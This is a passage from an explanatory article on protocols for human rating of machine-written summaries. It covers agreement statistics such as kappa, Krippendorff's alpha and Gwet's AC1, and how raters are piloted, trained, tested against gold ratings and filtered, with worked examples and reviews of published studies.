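# Rating protocols for human evaluation of machine-generated summaries: training raters, combining their ratings and asking follow-up questions

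## What is a rating protocol for summaries, and how is agreement between raters measured?

In automatic summarization, a computer program, today usually a large language model, writes a shorter version of a text, which is called the source. The people who judge the summaries are called raters. A rating protocol is the procedure for collecting their judgments. It specifies who rates, what they see, what questions they answer and in what order, and how the answers become a score. Programs can score summaries too, but research teams generally check those programs against human ratings, so faults in the ratings also affect these checks.

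Raters often disagree. If one gives a summary a 2 and another gives it a 4, the average of 3 matches neither rating, and a comparison between two summarization systems can depend on which raters took part. Research teams try to prevent this with pilot studies (small trial rounds) and training, several ratings per summary, follow-up questions about specific failures, written justifications, and discussion. Any of these might make ratings more accurate, or might only make them more alike, since two raters who share a misunderstanding can agree and both be wrong. Telling these effects apart requires knowing what goes into a protocol and what an agreement figure measures.

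### The choices behind a rating

Suppose a local newspaper prints this (invented) story:

> Councillors in Marlow Bay voted 6–3 on Tuesday to close the Hartley Road swimming pool in September. The pool opened in 1898, and an engineer puts the cost of repairs at £2.1 million. The council will reconsider if a buyer comes forward before August.

A program summarizes it as follows:

> Marlow Bay council voted to close its Victorian swimming pool on Tuesday and will sell the building in August.

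The summary wrongly reports a sale, when the story mentions only a possible buyer. It also leaves out the repair bill and the September date, though it reads well.

Whether this is a good summary depends on the dimension, the single aspect of quality that the rater has to judge. The summary fails on faithfulness, meaning whether the source supports everything in it, because of the sale. It does fine on grammar and coherence, and falls in between on coverage of the main ideas. Steen and Markert (2021), in *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, surveyed 58 papers from 2017 to 2019 that presented a new summarization system and had people rate its output. Of the 95 rating studies in those papers, 65 covered content in some form, 34 covered fluency and only 8 covered faithfulness. Dai, Karimi and Fang (2024) note in *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics* that interest has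 since moved towards faithfulness, because newer models write fluently but still get facts wrong. They also found that benchmarks can define the same dimension differently. Two well-known benchmarks both rate "consistency" with the source, but only one exempts personal and social statements, so the same summary can pass in one and fail in the other.

The question format matters as much. Here, raters can quickly answer no to a yes/no question such as "Does the source support everything in this summary?" A Likert scale, an ordered scale usually from 1 to 5 or 1 to 7, lets raters express how bad the failure is, but they disagree about that. One gives a 2 because the council never decided to sell, and another gives a 4 because the source supports most of the sentence. In a pairwise comparison, the rater sees two summaries of the same source and picks the better one. In best-worst scaling, the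 rater sees a larger set and picks only the best and the worst.

People use Likert scales differently from one another, and the same person can use them inconsistently. Tang, Fabbri and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Crowdsourcing Protocols for Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, asked 43 crowd workers to redo a total of 860 ratings a week after the first round. On the five-point scale, the same worker's rating of the same summary changed by an average of 0.92 points. Asking raters to compare summaries avoids the scale, but it only shows which summary is better, and both may be bad.

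Researchers have not settled on one rating format. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) found yes/no questions in 26% of 284 recent papers on long generated texts, pairwise comparison in 22%, Likert scales in 22% and plain numeric scales in 21%. In Steen and Markert's older sample of 95 studies, 43 used Likert-type questions and only 4 used yes/no questions. Yes/no questions seem to have become more common, though the older sample covers only summarization.

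A rating protocol also specifies who the raters are. Crowd workers, who take small paid jobs on websites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, are fast and cheap. Dai and colleagues report that when Gao and Wan (2022) used them to rate summaries of dialogues, five workers produced 7,000 ratings in a day. But the average consistency scores of 14 systems all fell between 3.206 and 3.400 on a five-point scale, a range too narrow for Gao and Wan to believe. Three students then produced 4,200 ratings in about ten days.

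"Expert" can mean several things. In news summarization it usually means someone with a background in language technology, though Dai and colleagues argue that the people who will write and read the summaries should have more of a say. Specialist texts need raters who know the subject. In *From Judgments to Issues* (Piccioli, Santin and colleagues, 2026), two people with doctorates in tax law rated machine-written summaries of Italian tax-court decisions. In the Marlow Bay case, any careful crowd worker could catch the invented sale, but judging whether the missing promise to reconsider is a serious gap might take someone who knows how councils work.

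Finally, a protocol specifies what raters see. They need the source to catch the invented sale, but they can judge coherence from the summary alone. Some teams save reading time by replacing the source with a reference summary, a model answer usually written by a person, but this can affect the scores. Dai and colleagues report that Zhuang and colleagues (2024) found that raters scored a summary lower when it was shown beside a reference, even a false one. Dai and colleagues also describe a study by Liu and colleagues (2023) in which some ratings were made without the source, while others measured how well a summary covered the source's important content. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.926. That is uncomfortably high for a dimension that is supposed to depend on the source, and it suggests that raters apply a general taste in summaries whatever the question.

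### Why raters disagree

*Beyond Consensus* (2026) sorts the causes of disagreement into those in the data, the task and the rater. The Marlow Bay summary has examples of each.

A careless rater sees "August" in both texts and ticks "faithful". This is plain error, and a second look would fix it.

The word "Victorian" is harder to rate. It is correct, because the pool opened in 1898 and Queen Victoria reigned until 1901, but the source doesn't give the date her reign ended. If the instructions don't cover outside knowledge, raters could defensibly mark the word as supported or unsupported. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) gives a real example in which a news story mentions that the golfer Jack Nicklaus wore a green jacket, and the summary says he won the Masters Tournament. A golf fan would consider this fully supported, but anyone else would have to look it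 up. About 9% of the paper's 2,044 summary sentences needed outside knowledge of this kind, which is a lot to leave to each rater's discretion.

The phrase "on Tuesday" is ambiguous. The vote took place on Tuesday, so the summary is right on one reading, but a reader could also think the pool closes on Tuesday. Ding and colleagues found the same kind of ambiguity in a sentence about a factory that moved because of "pollution concerns and protests in 2007". The source supports that date for the protests but not for the move. Two attentive raters with perfect instructions can still disagree about such a sentence unless the protocol lets them answer "ambiguous".

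Some raters also differ in what they value. A taxpayer may think that a summary without the £2.1 million has left out the main point, while a swimmer may not care. A rule could make both give the same answer, but it would have to put one rater's values ahead of the other's.

The share of disagreement due to each cause is not well established for summaries. The closest count comes from a different task, in which raters label names in a text as people, places or organizations. *Different Tastes of Entities* (2024) traced disagreements in three such datasets. Ambiguous text accounted for 6% to 16% of them. Rater error accounted for 10.5% in English, 41.5% in Danish and 67.2% in Bavarian, and changes in the guidelines between versions made up the rest. These shares vary too much to suggest a typical mix, and they also depend on how disagreements are classified. Disagreement over whether a supermarket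 chain is a place or an organization counted as rater error in the Bavarian data but would have counted as a change of guidelines in the English data.

### Raw agreement, kappa and alpha

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same answer. This share can be high by chance. For example, two raters who each answer "yes" 94% of the time without reading anything will still agree on most items.

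Cohen's kappa corrects for this. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures, gives the standard formula:

kappa = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the observed raw agreement, and Pe is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each answer. The numerator is the agreement beyond chance, and the denominator is the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and negative values mean worse than chance.

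For example, two raters judge whether each of 100 summaries is faithful. Both say yes to 90, both say no to 2, and they split on 8, with each rater saying no to four of those. Raw agreement is 0.92. Each rater has said yes 94 times and no 6 times. If they rated independently, the chance that both say yes would be 0.94 × 0.94 = 0.8836, and the chance that both say no would be 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.0036, so the expected agreement, Pe, is 0.8872. Kappa is then (0.92 − 0.8872) / (1 − 0.8872), or about 0.29.

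With a different set of summaries, the raters might still split on 8 but agree that 46 are good and 46 are bad. Raw agreement is still 0.92, but each rater now says yes half the time, so Pe drops to 0.50 and kappa is 0.42 / 0.50 = 0.84.

| | Mostly good summaries | Half good, half bad |
|---|---|---|
| Both yes | 90 | 46 |
| Both no | 2 | 46 |
| Split | 8 | 8 |
| Raw agreement | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Chance agreement (Pe) | 0.89 | 0.50 |
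| Cohen's kappa | 0.29 | 0.84 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.29 | 0.84 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.91 | 0.84 |

Statisticians call this the kappa paradox, and it occurs when one answer dominates. *Systematic Literature Reviews in Software Engineering* (2020) gives an example from screening research papers, where raw agreement was 80% but kappa was only 0.375. *Measuring agreement among several raters* (2023) summarizes the dispute over whether the paradox is a flaw in kappa. The statistician Kilem Gwet objects that Pe treats every rating as a random guess. His alternative, AC1 (AC2 for ordered scales), estimates chance agreement in a way that stays low when one answer dominates. Kraemer and colleagues reply that high reliability really is hard to reach when nearly all the items are alike.

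The reply is persuasive for summaries. In the first example, the two raters faulted 10 different summaries between them but agreed on only 2 of those. This is a problem if the raters are supposed to pick out the bad summaries, and it shows in the 0.29 but not in the 0.92. It is not a concern if the goal is only to estimate what share of the summaries is good, because both raters put that share at 94%.

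The tax-law study by Piccioli and colleagues has an extreme case. When the two experts rated the form of the summaries (readability, grammar, legal wording) on a five-point scale, their scores were identical in 78.6% of cases and never more than one point apart, yet kappa was −0.11 and Gwet's AC2 was 0.98. The published averages imply that both experts gave a 5 to 22 of the 28 summaries, one expert gave a 4 to four others, and the other gave a 4 to the remaining two. The high AC2 reflects their agreement that the summaries were excellent. But because they never marked down the same summary, their ratings contain no shared information about which summaries were weaker, and the low kappa reflects this. Piccioli and colleagues treat kappa as uninformative here and prefer AC2. It seems better to say that the coefficients measure different things, and to report both, as they did.

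Kappa has narrower limits too. It handles exactly two raters who have judged the same items, and in its basic form a 4 against a 5 is as bad as a 1 against a 5. A weighted version gives partial credit for near misses. Krippendorff's alpha goes further and allows any number of raters, missing ratings and ordered scales. It works from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − Do / De

Do is the disagreement observed between ratings of the same item, and De is the disagreement expected between ratings paired at random from the whole pool. For yes/no answers, a mismatch counts as 1 and a match as 0. For a Likert scale, one can use the squared difference, so 4 against 5 counts as 1 and 1 against 5 counts as 16. In the first example, Do is 0.08. The pool holds 188 yeses and 12 noes, so De, the probability that two ratings drawn from it at random differ, is 0.113. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.08 / 0.113, or 0.29.

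Alpha and kappa are close but not identical for two raters giving unordered answers with none missing, although James describes them as equivalent in that case. Kappa estimates chance agreement from how often each rater gives each answer, while alpha pools the two raters' answers. If the same rater had said "no" in all eight splits, kappa would rise slightly to 0.31 and alpha would stay the same.

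### Comparing agreement across studies

Many papers describe kappa using Landis and Koch's 1977 scale, on which 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair", 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" and anything above 0.80 is "almost perfect". *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (2025), for example, reports a kappa of about 0.73, or "substantial" agreement, on whether a summary sentence is too ambiguous to judge. In the worked example, the two raters' agreement is "fair" in one column and "almost perfect" in the other, even though the number of disagreements is the same. A threshold that ignores the mix of good and bad summaries is therefore a poor measure of how careful the raters were.

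The mix of good and bad summaries varies between studies and affects how much agreement they report. Tang and colleagues ran the same five-point protocol for factual consistency on two collections of news summaries. Alpha was 0.04 on one, where most summaries were rated 4 or 5, and 0.22 on the other, where quality varied more. Switching to best-worst scaling raised the first figure to 0.16 and the second only to 0.25. Which format produces higher agreement also depends on the dimension being rated. Steen and Markert had 60 raters judge summaries of 100 news articles. For coherence, alpha was 0.43 with ranking and 0.22 with a seven-point Likert scale. For repetition, the Likert scale had the higher alpha, 0.27 against 0.18, probably because most of the summaries had no repetition and ranking forced the raters to invent an order.

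Measured agreement also depends on which labels raters can choose from. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) collected summaries on which automatic error detectors had disagreed. Besides "consistent" and "unwanted", its raters had two labels for borderline cases: "benign", for an unsupported addition that a reader would accept, and "questionable". Alpha was 0.748 when only the two clear labels were counted, 0.679 when benign additions were grouped under "consistent", and 0.58 with "questionable" as a third category. A protocol that offered only yes and no would have avoided that drop, but it would also have hidden the borderline cases.

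Kappa can also be unreliable in small samples. If the raters in the lopsided example had agreed on "no" for two of the eight splits, kappa would have risen from 0.29 to 0.54. The same change in the balanced example would have raised it only from 0.84 to 0.88. When bad summaries are rare, kappa depends heavily on a handful of items, so a value reported without a confidence interval deserves little weight.

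A comparison between systems can also be reliable when agreement on single summaries is low. Steen and Markert randomly split their ratings into halves that shared neither raters nor articles. The average scores of the five sets of summaries correlated at 0.91 or higher across the halves, despite alphas between 0.18 and 0.43. A system's average score covers many raters, whose individual quirks largely cancel out, but this doesn't make the rating of any one summary more reliable.

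To compare rater agreement across two studies, a reader needs at least the raw agreement, how often raters chose each answer, the coefficient used and the number of items rated twice. Most papers do not report all four.

### How often papers report these measures

The best recent evidence on reporting is the review by Mei and colleagues. They began with 9,172 papers from the main computational linguistics conferences of 2023 to 2025. They then used keyword filters, followed by a majority vote among three language models, to select 1,891 papers that study long generated texts and use human raters. From the 2024 and 2025 papers in this set, they drew 356 to read by hand and excluded 72 that turned out not to belong, which left 284. Five coders answered 37 questions about each paper, including 20 about core details needed to repeat the study.

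Half the papers reported seven or fewer of those 20 details. Among the 77% that gave the number of raters, the median was three. Only 22% described any procedure for ensuring rating quality, such as training or a pilot study. About 30% said how they resolved disagreements, most often by majority vote or averaging. An agreement figure was given in 46% of the papers, and 17% gave the number of items it was based on. None used a power analysis, which calculates in advance how many ratings a study needs to detect a difference of a given size. The median sample was 170 items, and the papers don't explain why that should be enough.

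The phrase "three raters" can mislead because it may mean three ratings per summary rather than three people in total. Steen and Markert point out that a study with 100 summaries and three ratings for each could have used 3 people or 300, and only 26 of the 95 studies they examined described the design fully enough to tell.

These percentages measure what papers report. Mei and colleagues write that quality control is rarely employed, but a team may well have trained its raters and left that out for space, so the 22% is better read as a minimum for actual practice. However, the coders gave credit for any mention, however thin, which could push the figures up. They looked only at the first rating protocol in each paper, and only 26 of the 284 papers were about summarization, so the figures might not apply to summaries. Dai and colleagues cite an older count specific to summarization, by Koto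 and colleagues (2022), as finding a lower rate, with quality control described in 7 of 71 papers.

The hand-coded sample also contains nothing from 2023. A language model coded the larger set, but it matched the human coders only 58% of the time on the question about quality procedures, and Mei and colleagues rightly left its answers to that question out of their results. They checked the human coders on only five papers, where three of the coders matched the lead authors' consensus on 81% of the yes/no questions, with a kappa of 0.51.

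## How are raters piloted, trained and tested before their ratings count?

Papers that describe their raters as trained can mean very different things, so a reader has to check what the raters actually did. *Garbage In, Garbage Out?* (2019), a survey of machine-learning papers in social computing, counted only interactive training, in which raters could ask questions or get feedback on their answers, and excluded videos and detailed rulebooks. By this standard, 11 of 74 papers reported any training. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), a survey of language-technology papers, has looser coding rules, which count a practice round or earlier hands-on experience with the rating software as training.

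### A pilot that changes the instructions

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) describes an unusually detailed protocol for rating attribution, its term for faithfulness. Raters judged chatbot answers, descriptions of tables, and summaries of news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. The nine raters were paid, full-time staff in Hyderabad, India, who worked under a project manager. All were native speakers of Indian English, and none had a background in linguistics.

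Each rater answers up to two yes/no questions about a summary. The rater first sees the summary without its source and says whether all the information in it is interpretable. If so, the source appears, and the rater says whether it fully supports all of that information. The instructions suggest that raters put "according to the news article" in front of the summary and ask whether the result is accurate. Misleading wording, missing context and small changes of detail count as failures, and one unsupported detail fails the whole summary. Raters can also flag an item they cannot judge, for instance because the text is corrupted or the source requires expert knowledge.

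In the Marlow Bay example, the summary would pass the first question and fail the second, because the article doesn't report a sale. Now suppose the summary had been "They voted to close it on Tuesday". A rater who had just read the article would know who "they" are and what "it" is, and might not notice that the summary doesn't identify either. The source is hidden at first so that raters notice such omissions. Rashkin and colleagues note that people tend to forgive unclear writing, especially when the source is there to fill the gaps. In their experiments, they found that hiding the source was crucial for getting strict answers, though they don't give a figure for the size of the effect.

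The preparation went as follows:

1. The raters did a pilot of 50 to 100 items with the first version of the instructions, and wrote a justification for every rating.
2. The researchers read the ratings and justifications, looked for common errors, explained these to the raters and rewrote the instructions to stress the points that had caused trouble.
3. The researchers inspected a further portion of the ratings for errors that had persisted, and gave feedback again.
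4. The raters collected edge cases that they found hard to judge. The researchers ruled on these and used the recurring ones to expand the guidelines.
5. The rating team audited samples of its own finished work.

The justifications show what a rater who answered "no" objected to. One rater might fail the Marlow Bay summary because of the sale, and another because the source never calls the pool Victorian. Their ratings match, but the justifications show that the second rater needs a rule about outside knowledge.

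Justifications are also slow to write. Raters averaged 687 seconds per summary in the pilot, which required justifications. The main work didn't require them, and the average was 308 seconds at the start and 264 by the end. Rashkin and colleagues attribute the first drop mainly to the missing justifications, though the raters were also getting used to the task. They had learned the protocol on chatbot answers before they saw any summaries, so they weren't complete beginners even in the pilot.

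In the main study, five raters judged each summary, and the majority answer became its label. The agreement figures for summaries were:

| | Raw agreement between raters | Alpha between raters | Raw agreement with experts | Alpha with experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretable | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.60 | about 0 |
| Attributable | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.61 |

The experts were two of the paper's authors. They rated 50 summaries separately, then discussed them to reach a consensus, and could accept either answer when a case was truly ambiguous. The raters matched this consensus on attribution nearly as well as they matched one another, but on interpretability they matched it no better than chance. They were more lenient than the experts and accepted, for example, a summary that begins "in fact, it's an advert from cosmetics giant Revlon" and never explains what "it" is.

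So the raters shared a looser standard for interpretability than the authors', and the pilot, feedback and revised guidelines had not removed the difference. This doesn't prove the raters wrong. The experts had no more practice at the task than the raters, and they could take their time and talk. But no one could have detected the difference from the 0.80 alone.

The audits didn't reveal it either. A project lead on the rating team checked about 7% of the judgments on summaries and approved 98% of them. The approval rate rose from 67% in the first batch to 87%, 94% and then 100%, which Rashkin and colleagues read as raters absorbing the guidelines. That is plausible, but the 67% comes from only five or six judgments (6% of 88). They also noticed that approval rates were lower when audits covered more judgments, and concluded that the most representative figure was the 96% for table descriptions,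 where the lead checked about a quarter of the work. The auditor also belonged to the rating team, which a bigger sample would not fix. An auditor who shares the team's reading of "interpretable" will approve judgments that Rashkin and colleagues would reject.

### Testing trainees against gold ratings

A pilot of this kind tests the instructions as much as the raters, whereas comparing raters' scores with gold ratings that the researchers fixed in advance tests only the raters.

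*SEAHORSE* (2023), a collection of 96,645 rated summaries in six languages, used such a test. The raters were again full-time staff with a project manager. They got written instructions in English, with good and bad examples in the language they would be rating. The researchers prepared 109 summaries with gold ratings, and each trainee rated 20 to 30 of them. Trainees qualified if they did well. The others received feedback and rated another 10 to 20, for as many rounds as they needed. After problems came up during the main work, the researchers removed a small number of approved raters and all their ratings.

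Raters answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" to six questions. They judged comprehensibility, repetition and grammar from the summary alone, then saw the article and judged attribution, main ideas and conciseness. If they couldn't understand the summary, they skipped the other five questions. Most summaries got only one rating, but a subset got three, and overall raw agreement on that subset was 82%.

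| Question | Raw agreement | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensible | 0.93 | 0.49 |
| Free of needless repetition | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| Grammatical | 0.89 | 0.35 |
| Attributable to the source | 0.73 | 0.47 |
| Captures the main ideas | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| Concise | 0.72 | 0.41 |

Grammar has the third-highest raw agreement but the lowest alpha. This is another example of the kappa paradox, because raters passed most summaries on grammar but split about evenly between yes and no on attribution. Raters disagreed more than twice as often about attribution as about grammar, but when one rater failed a summary on grammar, a second rater was less likely to agree than when the failure was on attribution. Repetition scored high on both measures, probably because a repeated phrase is hard to miss and because the collection deliberately included undertrained models that repeated themselves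 a lot.

Under the instructions, a summary with unsupported information, or without the main ideas, cannot be a concise representation of the article. In more than 99% of the cases where raters answered no to attribution or main ideas, they also answered no to conciseness. This is good evidence that the raters had learned the rule, but not that their ratings were accurate. The rule also spreads mistakes, because a rater who wrongly fails a summary on attribution will then fail it on conciseness too.

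The attribution question follows the definition of Rashkin and colleagues, whose raters reached an alpha of 0.69 on it, against 0.47 in *SEAHORSE*. Rashkin's raters judged about 85% of the interpretable summaries attributable, and such a lopsided mix tends to lower alpha, so the mix doesn't explain their higher figure. Their closer coaching might explain it, but they also had easier judgments to make, because two of the three summarization systems they rated copied all or much of their text from the article. They also worked only in English, although the English raters in *SEAHORSE* had a raw agreement of 0.69 on this question, slightly below the average for all six languages. With this many differences, the two alphas can't show which training was better.

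Researchers can also use gold ratings to teach raters instead of testing them. In *MedMeta* (2026), a benchmark for model-written conclusions of medical reviews, raters first studied gold examples that came with the correct scores and highlighted reasons for them. In both uses, raters learn to answer as the researchers would. The researchers' answer is a matter of fact for the invented sale in the Marlow Bay summary, but for the word "Victorian" it is a convention, so a trainee who fails on that item hasn't necessarily read carelessly. A gold set should therefore contain only clear cases or explain the rule behind each unclear one.

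### Filtering crowd workers

Researchers usually can't coach crowd workers this closely, so they filter them instead. *Cicero* (2018), a paper on a system in which crowd workers argue about their answers, reports that filtering on gold questions alone didn't work because it didn't teach workers the rules. A quiz that gave feedback after each answer replaced it, training and selecting workers at the same time.

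*A Needle in a Haystack* (Zhang, Mille and colleagues, 2022) describes the most thorough attempt to test raters of summaries before their ratings count. The study started with 200 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers in the United States, all of whom had at least 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of 99% or more.

In the first step, a qualification task, workers read definitions of six dimensions with good and bad examples, then summarized the instructions in their own words. After that they rated three summaries, answering yes or no on each dimension, and the researchers compared the answers with their own. The last document came with an attention check, a highlighted instruction to ignore the task and select particular answers. Workers who passed the check and made at most one mistake went on to the second step, which tested endurance. To pass, they had to finish ten tasks of about five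 minutes each, rating four summaries per task from 1 to 10 on how well they captured the important information.

| Stage | Workers left |
|---|---|
| Started | 200 |
| Passed the attention check | 138 |
| Made at most one mistake | 26 |
| Finished the endurance task | 12 |
| Finished the final test task | 8 |

The whole process cost $514, or about $43 for each of the 12 workers. Of the 14 who dropped out in the second step, seven never started it. One of the 12 passed despite submitting most of the endurance tasks in less time than it takes to read the articles. Removing this worker raised alpha in the group from 0.396 to 0.454.

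In the final test, workers compared summaries with a reference summary and scored from 1 to 5 how much of the information in one also appeared in the other. The eight selected workers who finished had an alpha of 0.534, compared with 0.080 for 276 Mechanical Turk workers who had not gone through the two steps.

This is a large difference, but training might have had little to do with it. The selected workers had received instruction, but they had also passed two rounds of selection. They each did all 30 of the final tasks, while the others did two on average and had little chance to get used to the scale. Zhang and colleagues also gave the final test to eight workers who had not been through the two-step process. They came from CloudResearch, a service that helps researchers find reliable crowd workers, and their alpha was 0.513. If people can reach that level without the training, most of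 the gain probably comes from finding careful workers.

The two groups of workers agreed well with one another, but on a sample of 50 questions their scores had almost no correlation with the experts' scores (0.03 for the selected workers and 0.08 for the CloudResearch workers). The 95% confidence interval for the first figure runs from −0.61 to 0.65, however, and Zhang and colleagues rightly draw no conclusion from it. About ten data points would give an interval this wide, so the 50 questions seem to have provided much less information than their number suggests.

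The workers' poor match with the experts is still some reason to worry, because the experts' own inconsistency doesn't seem to fully explain it. The experts' alpha among themselves was only 0.52, but scores from GPT-4, a language model that is now obsolete, correlated with the same expert scores at 0.83, with an interval from 0.41 to 0.96. The expert scores evidently followed a pattern that could be detected, and there is no sign that the workers detected it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their process doesn't guarantee correct ratings and suggest adding a further check for correctness.

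### A rater who passed the test and then disagreed

Raters who agree closely with an expert in a pilot may not continue to do so afterwards. Wallace, Saha and colleagues (2020), in *Generating (Factual?) Narrative Summaries of RCTs*, used computer programs to summarize the results of several medical trials at once, and needed people to judge whether each summary agreed with human reviewers' conclusions about the same trials. Iain Marshall, a doctor and co-author, rated a pilot set of 50 summaries, five for each of ten medical reviews. The team then hired three candidates with medical training through the freelancing website Upwork and had them rate the same set.

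Only one candidate passed. The other two gave uniformly high scores, even to summaries that blatantly contradicted the reviewers' conclusions. Medical knowledge evidently did not prevent careless reading, and a pilot is a cheap way to find this out. The successful candidate had a weighted kappa of 0.535 with Marshall on factuality, the hardest dimension, and then rated 500 summaries for about $1,500.

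Marshall then rated another 50 of these summaries, from ten randomly chosen reviews, as a second check. Exact agreement was 80% on relevance and 68% on fluency. On factuality, kappa fell to 0.04, and Marshall's scores averaged 1.62 points higher on the five-point scale.

Wallace and colleagues attribute the disagreements mainly to the instructions. Typically, a review's authors had found no reliable evidence but cautiously hinted at a small benefit. If the machine summary reported only the lack of evidence, a rater could justify giving it full marks for getting the main conclusion right or deducting points for missing the hint, and the instructions didn't specify how many points to deduct. The researchers suggest specifying which score each kind of discrepancy should receive, and asking separately about the strength of the evidence and the direction of the finding. Marshall reviewed the large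 disagreements without knowing which program had written which summary, and found most of them reasonable. This is somewhat reassuring, although he was one of the two raters who had disagreed.

The difference in harshness may explain a good part of the collapse by itself. Suppose one rater gives three summaries a 1, a 2 and a 3, and another gives the same summaries a 3, a 4 and a 5. They rank the summaries identically, but their scores differ by an average of 2 points. Pairing their scores at random would also give an average gap of 2 points, because the second rater's lowest score equals the first rater's highest. Linearly weighted kappa is 1 minus the ratio of the actual gap to the random one, so here it is 0.

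Wallace and colleagues defend the ratings with a related argument. Both doctors ranked the five programs in broadly the same order, so a comparison between programs could be valid even if the scores were unreliable. This is fair, but Marshall rated summaries from only 20 reviews, too few for the differences between programs to be statistically significant in his ratings alone. The argument also doesn't help anyone who wants to know what share of the summaries was accurate, because a rater who is 1.62 points harsher will report a very different share.

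The pilot covered only ten reviews, so its figure of 0.535 was imprecise. It also measured how closely ratings matched those of one particular doctor. Inserting fresh gold items throughout the main work would have revealed the problem in time to fix the instructions.

### Requiring agreement before or during the work

Some newer protocols require raters to agree with one another before they start. *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025) presents the PDSQI-9, a questionnaire for judging machine-written summaries of patients' medical records on nine attributes. Three senior doctors tried out drafts until they all accepted the definitions and scoring instructions. They then rated three example cases and used them to train the seven raters, also doctors, in a live session. Five of the raters were one to five years past medical school,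 and two had at least ten years of experience. On the practice days that followed, the raters could ask questions and raise disagreements. Finally, they all rated three more cases independently, and the main work began once they agreed.

The raters completed 779 evaluations. The headline result is an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) of 0.867, while Krippendorff's alpha was 0.575. An ICC estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between summaries. The version used here describes the average score of all the raters, and it ignores any rater's constant harshness or leniency. Averages are more reliable than single ratings, and the standard Spearman–Brown formula relates the two:

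R = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

R is the reliability of the average of k raters, and r is the reliability of one. The published reliability table is based on five raters, so an R of 0.867 implies an r of about 0.57. This is almost the same as alpha, so the two figures don't conflict. A hospital could expect a reliability of 0.867 if it averaged the scores of five trained doctors, but only about 0.57 if it relied on one.

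Reliability also varied a lot between attributes. Alpha was 0.765 for whether the summary cited its sources properly and 0.663 for succinctness, but only 0.394 for accuracy and 0.146 for comprehensibility. The last figure is low because nearly all the summaries were comprehensible. The overall alpha might overstate the questionnaire's reliability. To get a wide range of quality, the researchers had two weaker models write half of the summaries and told them to make mistakes. Trained doctors would probably agree less about summaries from a real hospital system, which differ less in quality.

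The ratings of junior and senior doctors did not differ significantly, which the paper presents as a sign that the questionnaire works at different levels of experience. The comparison used 48 summaries. All the doctors had received the same training, so the comparison can't show whether the training made their ratings similar.

In *LLM-ReSum* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), three graduate students in computer science compared original summaries with versions that a language model had revised after evaluating them. They chose the better summary in each pair without knowing which was the original. Before starting, they went through the definitions with examples, practised on ten pairs, discussed the results and worked through edge cases. Each also had to reach a kappa above 0.70 on the practice task.

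Ten pairs are not many for this purpose. If both raters use each of two answers about equally often, one disagreement in ten gives a kappa of 0.80 and two give 0.60, so a single pair can decide whether someone passes. Nguyen and colleagues asked about four dimensions for each pair, and pooling these would make kappa somewhat steadier. Even then, a threshold like this can't reliably separate good raters from mediocre ones, though it can catch a serious misunderstanding.

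Checking continued during the main work. About 10% of the items were hidden attention checks with an obvious right answer, such as an accurate summary next to one with clear fabrications, and all three students passed every one. The software also required a justification of at least 50 characters for each choice. Alpha in the main study was 0.784. This is high for summaries, but choosing between two versions is simpler than scoring one summary on its own, and the revised version usually won. The hidden checks show that the students were paying attention, but not whether they would notice a subtler error, such as a possible buyer turning into a definite sale.

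In *Help Me Write a Story* (2025), a study of machine-written feedback on stories, raters first completed a tutorial and a quiz on three stories that experts had rated. After every batch, the researchers analysed each rater's agreement and working time. They graded the work of unusual raters by hand before deciding whether to drop it, and had other people redo about 360 responses. Grading by hand is valuable because a rater who often disagrees with the others may be careless or may be the only one who reads closely, and an automatic cut-off would remove both.

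*OpinSummEval* (Shen and Wan, 2023) went furthest in enforcing agreement. Two raters scored machine-written summaries of customer reviews from 1 to 5 on four dimensions, giving 11,200 scores in total. After a pilot, they worked in batches of ten sets of reviews. If kappa for a batch was below 0.61, they had to rate it again in the next round. Between rounds they could discuss and refine the guidelines, but the researchers forbade them to discuss which score to give, to avoid "false agreement".

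The final kappas were between 0.78 and 0.91, far above most figures for summaries, but they are hard to compare with those figures because the procedure couldn't end with a batch below 0.61. Some of the gain may well be real, since raters who discover that they read a definition differently can fix it. But raters who know that their batch failed also have a reason to score cautiously the second time, for instance by giving more middling scores. The ban on comparing scores prevents direct copying but not this. The high agreement is also surprising because the guidelines told raters they were free to apply their own detailed criteria. Agreement on the first attempt at each new batch would be a better indication of learning, since a rise from round to round would mean that what the raters learned carried over to new summaries.

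### Does training beat no training?

None of these studies of summaries compared trained raters with untrained raters from the same pool. Rashkin and colleagues, *SEAHORSE*, the PDSQI-9 team, Nguyen and colleagues, and Shen and Wan trained all their raters. Wallace and colleagues tested candidates but had no untrained group. Zhang and colleagues included workers with no preparation, but the trained group had also been heavily selected.

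The closest comparison comes from a different task. Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, asked Mechanical Turk workers whether short texts (stories, news articles and recipes) were written by a person or by GPT-3, a 2020 language model. Every item in this task has a known right answer, so researchers can measure accuracy directly instead of inferring it from agreement. Untrained workers were right 49.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

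The researchers then repeated the experiment with 1,170 new workers and three kinds of short training. Some workers got instructions to look for repetition and factual errors and not to rely on grammar, spelling or style. Others did three practice rounds and saw the right answer and an explanation after each guess. The rest also did three rounds, but with a human text and a machine text side by side. Nobody had to pass a test, so the results can't be due to selection.

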